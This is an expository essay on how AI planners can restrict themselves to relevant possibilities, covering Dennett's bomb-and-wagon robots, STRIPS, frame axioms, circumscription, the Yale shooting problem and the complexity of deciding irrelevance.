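# How an AI planner can limit itself to relevant possibilities, and why ruling out the irrelevant is just as hard

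## The problem: planning with only what matters

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before taking them. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current state, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a series of actions that leads from that state to the goal. Researchers have written such programs since the 1960s.

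Every action has countless consequences, and almost none of them matter. Someone who carries a plate to the table also changes the plate's distance from the Moon, the shadow under the lamp and the number of plates in the kitchen. People rarely think about such consequences, but a program may work through them one by one, or miss the one that matters, unless its design or training singles out the few possibilities worth considering. The question is how to single them out, and how much work that takes.

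### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a fable in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but never worked out that the bomb would travel with the wagon.

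The designers decide that a robot must deduce the side effects of its actions as well as the intended effects, so they build R1D1 to do both. Faced with the same wagon, R1D1 is still deducing when the bomb goes off. By then it has just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and has begun to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

So the designers build R2D1, which tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its task. R2D1 sits outside the door. When the designers yell at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant and putting each one on a list of things to ignore. It is still doing this when the bomb goes off.

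These robots are fictional, and the story doesn't prove anything about what machines can or cannot do. It caricatures programs that store knowledge as explicit sentences and deduce consequences from them. Still, R2D1's failure is odd, because its design includes the distinction that R1D1 lacked, yet it does no better than R1D1.

### The wagon as a planning task

Planning researchers describe situations like this in a compact notation called STRIPS, named after a 1971 planner. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) uses a version in which a planning task is a tuple $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$, where $F$ is a set of facts, $A$ a set of actions, $I$ an initial state and $G$ a goal.

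A fact (technically, a "fluent") is a single statement that is true or false at a given moment. Eight facts are enough to describe the wagon example: the robot holds the key; the door is unlocked; the wagon is in the room; the battery is on the wagon; the bomb is on the wagon; the battery is outside; the bomb is in the room; the walls are white. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. At the start, the door is locked, the battery is not outside, and the other six facts are true. The goal consists of two facts: the battery is outside, and the bomb is in the room.

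An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold (or must not hold) before the robot can carry it out, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. To get from a state $s$ to the state after action $a$, strike out the facts that the action makes false and add the facts that it makes true:

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus DEL(a)) \cup ADD(a)$$

Everything else carries over. These five actions make a small but complete version of the task:

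| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door | robot holds the key | door is unlocked | nothing |
| Lift the bomb off the wagon | door is unlocked; wagon is in the room; bomb is on the wagon | nothing | bomb is on the wagon |
| Pull the wagon out, bomb aboard | door is unlocked; wagon is in the room; battery is on the wagon; bomb is on the wagon | battery is outside | wagon is in the room; bomb is in the room |
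| Pull the wagon out, bomb off | door is unlocked; wagon is in the room; battery is on the wagon; bomb is *not* on the wagon | battery is outside | wagon is in the room |
| Paint the walls | door is unlocked | nothing | walls are white |

Dennett's fable includes neither lifting the bomb down nor painting. The task here can't be solved without the lifting, and the painting represents all the things a robot could do that have no bearing on its battery. Pulling the wagon takes two rows because, in this simple form of the notation, an action's effects can't depend on what the wagon is carrying.

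A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that ends in a state where every fact in the goal holds. Here the plan is to unlock the door, lift the bomb off the wagon, and pull the wagon out. R1's mistake is that its description of pulling the wagon with the bomb aboard lacks the table entry that makes "bomb is in the room" false. R1 therefore predicts that unlocking the door and pulling the wagon are enough to get the battery outside and leave the bomb in the room.

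### How large the unrestricted space is

With $n$ facts, each true or false, there are $2^n$ states. The wagon's eight facts give 256 states, twenty facts give just over a million, and a hundred give about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. Some of these states are impossible, such as one where the battery is outside while sitting on a wagon in the room, but the notation does not exclude them. A half-page task description can define more states than any computer could store.

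Sequences of actions multiply in the same way. A planner with $b$ actions to choose from at each of $d$ steps can form $b^d$ sequences. Five actions over three steps give 125 sequences, or 156 counting the shorter ones ($1 + 5 + 25 + 125$). In the wagon task, the preconditions permit only 13 of the 125, and exactly one of those reaches the goal. Ten actions over ten steps give ten billion sequences. A computer that checks a million a second would finish in under three hours, but with twenty steps it would need about three million years.

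Irrelevant facts and actions increase these counts as much as relevant ones do. Without the colour of the walls, the wagon task has 128 states instead of 256, and without the painting action, it has 64 three-step sequences instead of 125. If the robot's memory held twenty more irrelevant facts, such as the temperature of the corridor and the day of the week, the number of states would rise to 268,435,456, although the task of saving the battery would be unchanged.

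Crafting in the video game Minecraft shows how many possibilities a planner can face outside toy examples. *Plancraft* (2024), a set of test problems for planning programs, has 859 recipes, 976 kinds of item, 46 positions for items and quantities of up to 64. If any item could be in any position in any quantity, there would be more than $10^{220}$ arrangements. The game permits far fewer, but *Plancraft* reports that the space is still too large for classical planners on all but the simplest tasks.

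A large space does not by itself make a task hard, because a good planner never lists it all. The wagon task with twenty idle facts still has a three-step plan, and a planner that somehow ignored those facts would find it as easily as before. But no known method works quickly in every case. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) cites Bylander's 1994 proof that deciding whether a task has any plan is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. This result concerns the worst case, and everyday tasks may be much easier.

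The benefit of ignoring irrelevant possibilities is also limited. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time, the shortest plan for $d$ disks has $2^d - 1$ actions. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) uses this figure to mark the limits of its own search method. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. Every move is necessary, so even a planner that never considered a wrong possibility would have to write them all down.

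### What a smaller space must do

A planner's relevant-possibilities space is the limited set of outcomes, facts and actions it considers for a given task. The phrase is descriptive rather than an established term, and researchers have studied the idea under other names, including relevance analysis (marking, before the search, which facts and actions could bear on the goal), state abstraction (treating states as one when their differences do not matter to the task) and option generation (coming up with a few candidate actions to consider).

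Such a space has to leave out nearly everything but include the bomb, and the planner has to arrive at it before the bomb goes off. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own, since a planner can leave out the wall colour by considering nothing, or include the bomb by considering everything. The time limit makes them hard to meet together, because deciding what to leave out uses time the planner also needs for planning. Dennett says the robots need a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and adds that it cannot choose what to use by going through everything it knows.

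He asks only for the standard people meet, which is to have expectations that are reliable but not foolproof. People who have planned how to move a piano still get it stuck on something they could have foreseen. They meet this standard even in tasks as dull as making a sandwich at midnight, which depends on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives.

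In a 1984 Oxford talk, published in Slovak translation as *Cesta k inteligencii* in the journal *Filozofia*, Dennett (2024) argued that any finite decision-maker has to divide up the states of its world, and that this division gives it a notion of possibility. A designer might start by treating some things as fixed, so that the creature doesn't have to track them. Human vision, for example, seems to work on the assumption that moving things have rigid parts. Other things change but don't matter enough to track. An anteater eats ants in batches and follows none of them, whereas a bird that catches insects in flight has to follow each one. The remaining things both vary and matter. The creature can track some of them but has to treat the others as random, because predicting them would take more effort than it can manage. The open alternatives, such as that an item may turn out to be in state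 A, B or C, belong to this remaining group. They are possible relative to what the creature knows, so learning more can rule some of them out.

A robot at the door might treat the floor's ability to bear the wagon as fixed, ignore the colour of the walls, track the bomb's clock, and treat the arrival of a person in the corridor as unpredictable. This division is sensible because someone who already understands bombs and batteries made it. Natural selection made the anteater's, over a very long time and for a narrow range of food. A robot that deals with a wagon one day and a teapot the next needs a different division for each. Dennett admits that such simplifications can accumulate like rounding errors, and he offers no general method for making them.

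### Three problems under one name

Dennett called this the frame problem. The term covers at least three separate questions, and some of the disagreement over whether anyone has solved it comes from people answering different ones.

When the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term "frame problem" in 1969, they meant a problem of representation: how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. Given one rule about painting and one about moving, classical logic lets us conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. That conclusion requires extra statements,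 called frame axioms, and a great many of them are needed. The wagon task pairs five actions with eight facts, and 32 of the 40 pairings are non-changes.

Even with tidy notation, a program has to update its memory after each action, and it could spend all its time checking facts that have not changed. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. Its memory also contains the room temperature, the date and the colour of the teapot. Most planners of this kind update only the facts they have some reason to change and leave the rest alone, which the AI researcher Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy. This is fast, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's memory may still place the spoon in the cupboard.

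The relevance problem proper is how to know what matters. Dennett separates it from the others, and from the problem of learning from experience, by giving R1D1 perfect knowledge. The robot might know that pulling the wagon will make the wheels squeak with probability 0.7864, that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. Even though all the numbers are right, it still has to find the one about the bomb. What matters also depends on the job. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or wipe the shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus used this problem to argue against whole programmes of research on thinking as computation.

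McCarthy thought the wider question should have a different name. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), his generally friendly comments on a 1982 draft of Dennett's essay, he proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow question, which he considered essentially solved by formal methods of drawing conclusions that later information can overturn. For the wider question he liked McDermott's label, the "prediction problem". He also objected to Dennett's image of a walking encyclopedia that strolls off a cliff despite all its knowledge of cliffs. An encyclopedia cannot walk, he argued, so besides the knowledge there has to be a mechanism that uses it. In a later draft, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), he conceded that the original paper had not explained the problem clearly enough and that "persistence problem" might have been a better name.

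Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, reports that McDermott and Hayes both regarded the philosophers' questions as unconnected to the original frame problem. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, quotes Hayes's verdict that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." Dennett knew that he was stretching the term "frame problem" and apologised for it, but he argued that if a solution to the narrow problem only moves the difficulty elsewhere, that difficulty deserves the name more than the narrow problem does.

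McCarthy's naming proposal is the more useful one, with "frame problem" for the question about logic and "relevance problem" for the question about what to consider. But Dennett has a point about the substance. According to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved, usually by a rule that facts persist unless something is known to change them. With such a rule, R1's designers would not have needed any of the 32 statements about what stays the same, but R1 would still have believed the bomb was in the room.

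## Fixing the possibilities by hand: action models and default persistence

The oldest way to limit a planner's possibilities is for a person to choose them. A designer writes down the facts the planner will track and the actions it can take, as in the wagon task, and the planner never considers anything else. The designer still faces the narrow frame problem, which is how to account for everything an action does not change.

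### Statements about what does not change

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) formalised the use of a telephone. They had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. They warn, in a passage sciolizer quotes in *the history of the frame problem* (2017), that $n$ actions and $m$ changeable facts might need $n \times m$ such assumptions. The true number is a little lower, because in a few of these pairs the action does change the fact.

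The wagon task has 32 of these frame axioms. To prove that its three-step plan works, a robot needs three statements about change: unlocking the door makes it unlocked, lifting the bomb takes it off the wagon, and pulling the wagon brings the battery outside. It also needs nine frame axioms. Unlocking the door must leave the wagon in the room, the battery on the wagon, the bomb on the wagon and the bomb in the room. Lifting the bomb must leave the door unlocked, the wagon in the room, the battery on the wagon and the bomb in the room. Pulling the wagon with the bomb off must leave the bomb in the room. The proof doesn't use the other 23 axioms, but the designer has to write them because the robot might need them for another goal. If the designer adds the temperature of the corridor to the robot's facts, they must write five more frame axioms.

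Dennett points out that a blanket rule such as "blue things stay blue" becomes false as soon as the robot can paint something red. Almost any fact can change under some action, so each pairing of an action and a fact needs its own statement, which takes much more writing than a blanket rule would. The early version of Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, could go through all its frame axioms by brute force because its world was so bare.

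### Only the listed effects occur

The STRIPS planner of 1971 dispensed with frame axioms by adopting the convention that an action changes only the facts listed as its effects. In the wagon task, this convention, called the STRIPS assumption, replaces 40 pairings with the eight changes in the table, and the program never has to prove that the walls are still white.

It also hardly reasons about actions. Pollock explains in *Planning Agents* that the first AI planner, in 1969, worked by deduction, but almost all later ones search through ready-made descriptions. A person works out what each action would do and writes the answer into the lists. Pollock calls this a kludge, though a helpful one. Each entry has to be a single fact, because a planner that makes no inferences could not get "the battery is outside" from "the battery is outside and the bomb is in the room". Some later planners do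 some limited reasoning about consequences, but only with restricted kinds of logic.

Researchers who wanted a program to reason about its actions had to build the rule that facts persist by default into the logic itself. Classical logic can't accommodate this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, and default persistence has an open-ended list of exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one such exception: moving an object normally leaves its colour unchanged, but not if it is moved into a pot of paint. A program that learns about the paint has to withdraw its conclusion that the colour stayed the same.

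### Circumscription

McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, a paper of 1980, proposed a way to draw conclusions that later information can overturn. To circumscribe a property is to assume that the only things that have it are those that must have it, given what is known. If $A$ is the known facts and $P$ the property, the rule is:

$$\big[A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x))\big] \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

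Here $\Phi$ is any candidate for a narrower version of $P$. If $\Phi$ meets every requirement the known facts place on $P$, and everything with $\Phi$ also has $P$, then only things with $\Phi$ have $P$.

Suppose a program is given only the facts that A, B and C are blocks. Let $\Phi$ mean "is A, B or C". This $\Phi$ meets the requirements, so the program concludes that A, B and C are the only blocks. If someone then adds that D is a block, the conclusion no longer follows. If the program is given only the fact that A is a block or B is a block, circumscription gives the weaker result that either A is the only block or B is. Two equally small sets of blocks satisfy the facts, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

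McCarthy later applied circumscription to the frame problem by introducing a property called abnormality. A fact that holds before an event still holds afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. The designer lists the known abnormalities, such as the bomb's location in the room when the robot pulls the wagon carrying it. Circumscribing abnormality should then imply that everything else stays the same, without any frame axioms.

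### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested default persistence on an example with four axioms: a person is alive at the start; loading a gun makes it loaded; shooting the person with a loaded gun kills the person and is abnormal with respect to staying alive; and a fact persists through an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. In the example, someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots the person.

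Any sequence of states that fits these axioms contains at least one abnormality, and two sequences contain exactly one:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

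Nothing in the axioms links waiting to unloading. But if a program starts from the end and assumes that the person normally survives, it can infer that the gun wasn't loaded, and so that something abnormal happened during the wait. Circumscription ranks one set of abnormalities above another only if the first is contained in the second. Neither sequence's set contains the other's, so both sequences count as minimal, as with the two blocks. The program can therefore conclude only that the person is alive or dead after the shot.

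Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other logics for default reasoning, including one that McDermott had helped to invent. They argued that people want the sequence in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and that none of the three logics could express that preference. Even this preference isn't always right. If years had passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to doubt that the gun was still loaded. Hanks and McDermott acknowledged that other researchers were already building logics that could favour late abnormalities. But they objected that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," since someone first has to work out which conclusions are sensible and then find an axiom that yields them.

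The example shows that naive minimisation, which treats all exceptions alike whatever their order or cause, fails. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), tells how the example also cast doubt on the frame default, a rule that Raymond Reiter had proposed in 1980. Under this rule, if a fact held before an action and it is consistent to assume that it still holds, we can conclude that it does. Hanks and McDermott had not tested that rule, but had instead used Reiter's logic to minimise abnormality.

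Work on programming helped revive the frame default. In 1987 researchers noticed that the language Prolog, which treats any statement it can't prove as false, already worked much like Reiter's defaults. Faster programs for this kind of reasoning followed. By 2001 a version of the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed.

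### One formula for each fact

Another solution, within classical logic, is to list the possible causes of each change. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, credits this approach to Andrew Haas and gives an example. If a robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterward, the action was putting the object down. Any other action therefore leaves the object in the robot's grip, and no one has to go through the other actions one by one.

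In 1991 Reiter turned this into a standard form, the successor state axiom. Each changeable fact $F$ gets one formula, in which $do(a,s)$ is the situation after action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \mathit{Makes}_F(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\,\mathit{Ends}_F(a,s)\big)$$

$F$ is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was already true and the action did not end it. The designer specifies $\mathit{Makes}_F$ and $\mathit{Ends}_F$, the conditions under which an action makes $F$ true and ends it, respectively.

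For the bomb's place in the wagon task, no action makes the fact true, and one action can end it:

$$\mathit{BombInRoom}(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \mathit{BombInRoom}(s) \land \neg\big(a = \mathit{pull} \land \mathit{BombOnWagon}(s)\big)$$

Because the formula can mention what is on the wagon, the two rows for pulling in the earlier table become a single action. The formula for the bomb's place on the wagon is simpler:

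$$\mathit{BombOnWagon}(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \mathit{BombOnWagon}(s) \land a \neq \mathit{lift}$$

A robot with these formulas can check R1's plan. After the robot unlocks the door, the bomb is still in the room and on the wagon. If the robot pulls the wagon now, the condition in brackets is true and the bomb leaves the room. If it lifts the bomb down first, the bomb is no longer on the wagon, so the condition is false and the bomb stays in the room.

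Eight formulas of this kind, plus one precondition formula per action, describe the whole task. Adding an idle fact requires one formula instead of five frame axioms. The formulas also prevent the gun from becoming unloaded without a cause. It is loaded after an action if the action was loading or if it was loaded before, so waiting doesn't change whether it is loaded.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that these axioms solve the representational part of the frame problem but leave an inferential part, which is deriving, step after step, that unchanged facts are unchanged. The formulas are also only as accurate as their list of causes. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, note that the basic logic of situations used here has no durations, simultaneous actions or outside events. The eight formulas therefore leave out the bomb that destroys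 R1D1 and R2D1, which is an outside event with a deadline because it goes off by itself while the robot is thinking.

### What travels with the wagon

The bomb's formula mentions the wagon because whoever wrote it knew that things on a wagon move with it. Without that condition, the robot would validly deduce that the bomb stays in the room. Deciding which indirect effects to include, and how, is the ramification problem. Dennett gives a domestic example. If carrying a plate to the table is described as changing only the plate's location, the description implies that the turkey on it stays in the kitchen. A designer can patch the description of "carry" or "plate", but Dennett expects each patch to create new trouble elsewhere.

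A general rule, such as that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, would be better than a patch, but simple STRIPS lists can't express such a rule. Listing the causes of each change also becomes harder when effects follow from other effects, and Lifschitz says this is why the Shuttle programmers used the frame default. They wrote that flipping a switch changes its position, and left the further effects to rules describing the machine. Similarly, an action could be described as moving only the wagon, with a rule to infer that the bomb, the battery and anything else on board move too. Logic can therefore handle indirect effects if someone supplies the rules.

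But there is no limit to how many true rules could be added. Pollock gives the example of striking a match, which displaces some air, slightly warms the atmosphere, very faintly illuminates Alpha Centauri and makes the match unavailable for later. Most of these effects usually don't matter, but which ones belong in the description depends on the problem the planner is about to face. For example, feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier. If the cat is balancing on a board that will collapse under the extra weight, a good plan has to include shoring up the board or moving the cat.

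### The rowing boat and the bridge

Preconditions are just as open-ended. McCarthy observes that crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other, and that someone can always think of another requirement. He called this the qualification problem. He proposed writing that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then circumscribing the things that prevent it. If the known facts don't imply a missing oar, a leak or any other obstacle, the program assumes that the boat can cross. Pollock adds that much of the difficulty comes from demanding plans that are certain to work, when people settle for plans that are likely to work.

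McCarthy used an old puzzle to show what a planner gains and loses by leaving things out. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. The computer scientist Saul Amarel had described each state of the puzzle with just three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. Only 32 such triples are possible, some of them illegal, and eleven crossings solve the puzzle.

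In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of the 1980 paper, McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. After McCarthy excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

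Amarel's triples rule all of this out in advance. Three digits can't represent a bridge, so a program that searches through them spends no time considering one, but it also can't use one that is in plain sight. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to write into the puzzle that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, since people don't need to be told. He wanted a program to get from the English wording to Amarel's triples by common sense. Circumscription lets it conjecture that there is no bridge, and withdraw the conjecture if someone mentions one. According to McCarthy, convention guarantees this conclusion in a puzzle, but a person who met these six travellers beside a real river should treat it as a hypothesis.

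He also did not think that probabilities would work instead. It is hard to estimate how likely a bridge is, given three missionaries and three cannibals with the habits described. And people settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle, with no bridge or sea monster, before they have thought of such possibilities, let alone estimated their probabilities.

That seems right as a description of people, but circumscription does not explain how they do it. A program that circumscribes assumes that the facts it is given include all the relevant ones, and McCarthy says that its conclusions are correct only if they do. In the example, he asks the reader to imagine that common sense knowledge, "or at least the relevant part of it", is already in logical form, which means that someone must have already picked out the relevant part.

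### Stereotypes stored in advance

A designer can also prepare whole situations instead of separate facts and actions. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky proposed "frames", and Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed "scripts". Both are stored descriptions of typical situations, with the features to expect and the things to attend to. *Frame Axioms*, a page of course notes, warns that Minsky's technique is unrelated to the frame problem despite the shared word. A script for a midnight snack might cover the fridge, the bread, the knife and the order in which to use them. A robot following it would check whether there was any turkey left, assume that the mayonnaise would spread, and never consider the colour of the walls.

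Dennett grants that programs of this kind behave well while the world matches the stereotype or departs from it in ways the designer foresaw. When something else happens, they tend to carry on regardless, like an insect repeating a fixed routine. The designer then adds a provision for that case, but the program remains unprepared for the next unforeseen one. He calls this an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems a robot is likely to meet. People use stereotypes too, but they make their own, and they have some deeper understanding to draw on when a stereotype fails, such as when the mayonnaise turns out to be concrete. In 1984 he knew of no workable account of how experience might guide the writing of scripts.

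### The designer's share of the work

The frame problem, as a question about logic, now has several good solutions, and engineers have used them on real machines. All of them start from a description that a person wrote. Even default persistence depends on that person's vocabulary, because it works only for facts that mostly stay the same. Jerry Fodor used an invented property, being a "fridgeon", to show that a person could easily choose a vocabulary whose facts don't.

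Pollock concludes from this that the operator generally has to know how the problem will be solved before deciding which actions and effects to give a planner, "but this makes the planner superfluous." That conclusion is too strong for a machine with a fixed set of parts. The Shuttle programmers could describe the switches, wires and valves once, and the program could then work through combinations of failures that nobody had solved beforehand. Their description stayed useful because the parts and the ways they could affect each other didn't change from one problem to the next.

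Pollock's argument is much stronger for a robot that has to deal with cats, matches and boards, where the next problem may depend on an effect that no earlier problem involved. It also applies to the wagon task. The task's eight facts include the position of the bomb and leave out the squeak of the wheels because whoever chose them had already read Dennett's story.

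## Why finding the irrelevant is no easier than finding the relevant

A designer who can't foresee what will matter could give a robot far more facts than any one task needs and let it discard the useless ones. R2D1 is designed to do this, but it is still outside the door when the bomb goes off, just as R1D1 was. It fails even though discarding facts sounds easier than planning, since anyone can see that the colour of the walls has nothing to do with saving a battery.

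### The cost of R2D1's list

R2D1 has to derive an implication before it can put it on its list of things to ignore, and deriving implications used up R1D1's time. R2D1 also has to judge each implication and write it down. If deriving an implication takes time $c$, and judging and listing it takes time $j$, then handling $N$ implications takes R1D1 $Nc$ and takes R2D1 $N(c+j)$.

$N$ can easily be large. In its last proof, R1D1 compares the number of times its wheels turn with the number of wheels, but it could compare any other two quantities in the same way. A robot that keeps track of 1,000 quantities can make 499,500 comparisons. At a thousandth of a second each, R1D1 would take about eight minutes and 20 seconds. R2D1 also has to judge each comparison, so if judging takes as long as deriving, it would need about 16 minutes and 39 seconds. With a ten-minute fuse, R1D1 would have more than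 a minute and a half left to act, while R2D1 would be little more than halfway through.

Labelling implications can save time if the robot draws no further conclusions from those it labels irrelevant. Suppose that each implication leads to ten more, and that the robot looks three levels deep. R1D1 derives 1,110 implications ($10 + 100 + 1{,}000$). If R2D1 follows up only the one in ten that it labels relevant, it derives 30. But this works only if nothing important follows from an implication that looks unimportant. The turning of the wagon's wheels seems as irrelevant as the colour of the walls, but turning wheels shake the wagon, and shaking sets off this kind of bomb. To label the turning of the wheels correctly, the robot has to work out what follows from it, which is the work that the label was supposed to save.

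The robot could also dismiss a whole class of implications, such as everything about colour, without deriving any of them. This takes almost no computation, but it fails when colour matters, as when the robot has to choose between a red wire and a blue one. So the procedural argument shows only that labelling conclusions one by one after deriving them can't reduce the work of deriving them. It leaves open whether a robot could recognise irrelevance some other way.

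### Axioms about what to ignore

The designers could also put the labels into the robot's knowledge from the start, as axioms about what is relevant to what, alongside its axioms about wagons and doors. Minsky explained in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) that this doesn't help because classical logic is monotonic, so a new axiom about relevance can add conclusions but can't remove any.

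Suppose the robot's axioms imply that the walls will still be white after it pulls the wagon out. The designers then add an axiom that wall colours are irrelevant to saving batteries. The robot can still prove that the walls will be white, and it can now also prove that this is irrelevant. Minsky, whom Dennett quotes, calls the extra theorems "annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

Minsky gives the example of a system that must not cross the road when a car is coming. The system will hardly ever be able to prove that no car is coming. If it has read in a physics book that intense fields bend light, it may even have to consider whether a mad scientist has built an invisible car. Or suppose a system has the rule that if A is near B, and B is near C, then A is near C. Applying the rule once or twice is useful, but applying it enough times would make everything near everything else. The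 designers would like to tell the system to stop after about three uses unless it has a good reason to go on. An axiom can't express that instruction, because the instruction is about when to make a deduction, not whether the deduction is valid.

Minsky's argument doesn't apply directly to circumscription and other logics that can withdraw conclusions. But these logics withdraw conclusions that new information has made doubtful, and the robot has no reason to doubt that the walls are white. It should keep that belief, which it may need tomorrow if someone asks it to paint, but avoid spending time on it today. In *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, Israel (1980) objected on related grounds that the motivation for these logics confuses questions about proof with questions about knowledge.

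Moore replied more directly in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982). He agreed that a system needs some way to choose which inferences to make, but argued that the early theorem-proving programs failed because they controlled deduction badly, not because logic itself was at fault. Many of them worked only backwards from the question, so that every step would be relevant to it. Moore uses the rule that a number $x$ is less than $y$ if $x + 1$ is less than $y$ to show how this can fail. To prove that 3 is less than 5, a program working backwards checks whether 4 is less than 5, then whether 5 is, then 6, and so on. Unless it already has one of the answers stored, it never stops, even though each check is relevant to the one before. A program working forwards from the known fact that 3 is less than 5 uses the same rule to derive that 2, 1 and 0 are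 also less than 5, and then stops.

The remedy is to attach advice to each rule about how to use it. In the simplest version, a person writes the rule with an arrow showing the direction in which to apply it. In a more ambitious version, the program works out the direction itself, using knowledge about its own rules. Moore's reply limits what Minsky's argument proves. Relevance can't be just one more axiom for the same prover, but it can go into the part of the program that chooses the next step. Someone still has to supply the advice, though, or the program has to work it out in the limited time it has to act.

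### Two definitions of irrelevance

*Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation* (Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler, 1997) defines two kinds of irrelevance for planning tasks like the wagon task. A fact or an action is *completely irrelevant* if it is not part of any plan for the task. It is *solution-irrelevant* if it may appear in some plans but isn't necessary for generating one, so that deleting it doesn't change whether the task has a plan.

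Applied to the five actions of the wagon task, the definitions give a slightly surprising result:

| Action | In at least one plan? | In every plan? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door | yes | yes | relevant |
| Lift the bomb off the wagon | yes | yes | relevant |
| Pull the wagon out, bomb off | yes | yes | relevant |
| Paint the walls | yes | no | solution-irrelevant |
| Pull the wagon out, bomb aboard | no | no | completely irrelevant |

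Painting the walls isn't completely irrelevant, because unlocking the door, painting the walls, lifting the bomb and pulling the wagon is a valid plan. The only completely irrelevant action is the one that destroyed R1, pulling the wagon out with the bomb aboard. No valid plan can include it, because no action brings the bomb back once it has left the room. These definitions therefore identify the actions a plan can or must use, but not the actions a robot should think about, since R1 needed to think about that action to avoid it.

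Ignoring every solution-irrelevant action could also leave the robot with no way to do its task. Suppose that it could lift the bomb off the wagon either by hand or with a crane. Each action is solution-irrelevant because the robot could do the other instead, but if it ignores both, no plan for the task remains.

Nebel and colleagues also describe two weaker notions that a program can compute quickly. A program can work back from the goal, collecting the actions that make goal facts true, then the facts these actions require, and so on. Anything it never reaches is *goal-irrelevant*. If it works forwards from the initial state in the same way, anything it never reaches is *initial-state irrelevant*.

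These quick tests fail to rule out many irrelevant actions. Suppose the robot can paint white walls red and red walls white, and the goal requires the walls to be white at the end, as they already are. The backward test keeps both actions, because painting red walls white makes a goal fact true and requires red walls, which the other action supplies. A person sees at once that the robot should leave the walls alone, but Nebel and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how a program could detect such cases in general. *The GRT Planning System* (2011) describes a similar limit. It gives a rule for removing irrelevant colours from a task, but deciding whether a whole city and its objects can safely be removed may be as hard as solving the original problem.

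### Why an exact test is as hard as planning

According to Theorem 1 of the 1997 paper, deciding complete irrelevance and deciding solution irrelevance in propositional STRIPS are both PSPACE-complete under polynomial Turing reductions. In propositional STRIPS, every fact and action is spelled out individually, as in the wagon task. A polynomial Turing reduction solves one problem using the answers to a reasonable number of questions about another, with a reasonable amount of work in between. If irrelevance and planning reduce to each other this way, a fast method for either would give a fast method for the other.

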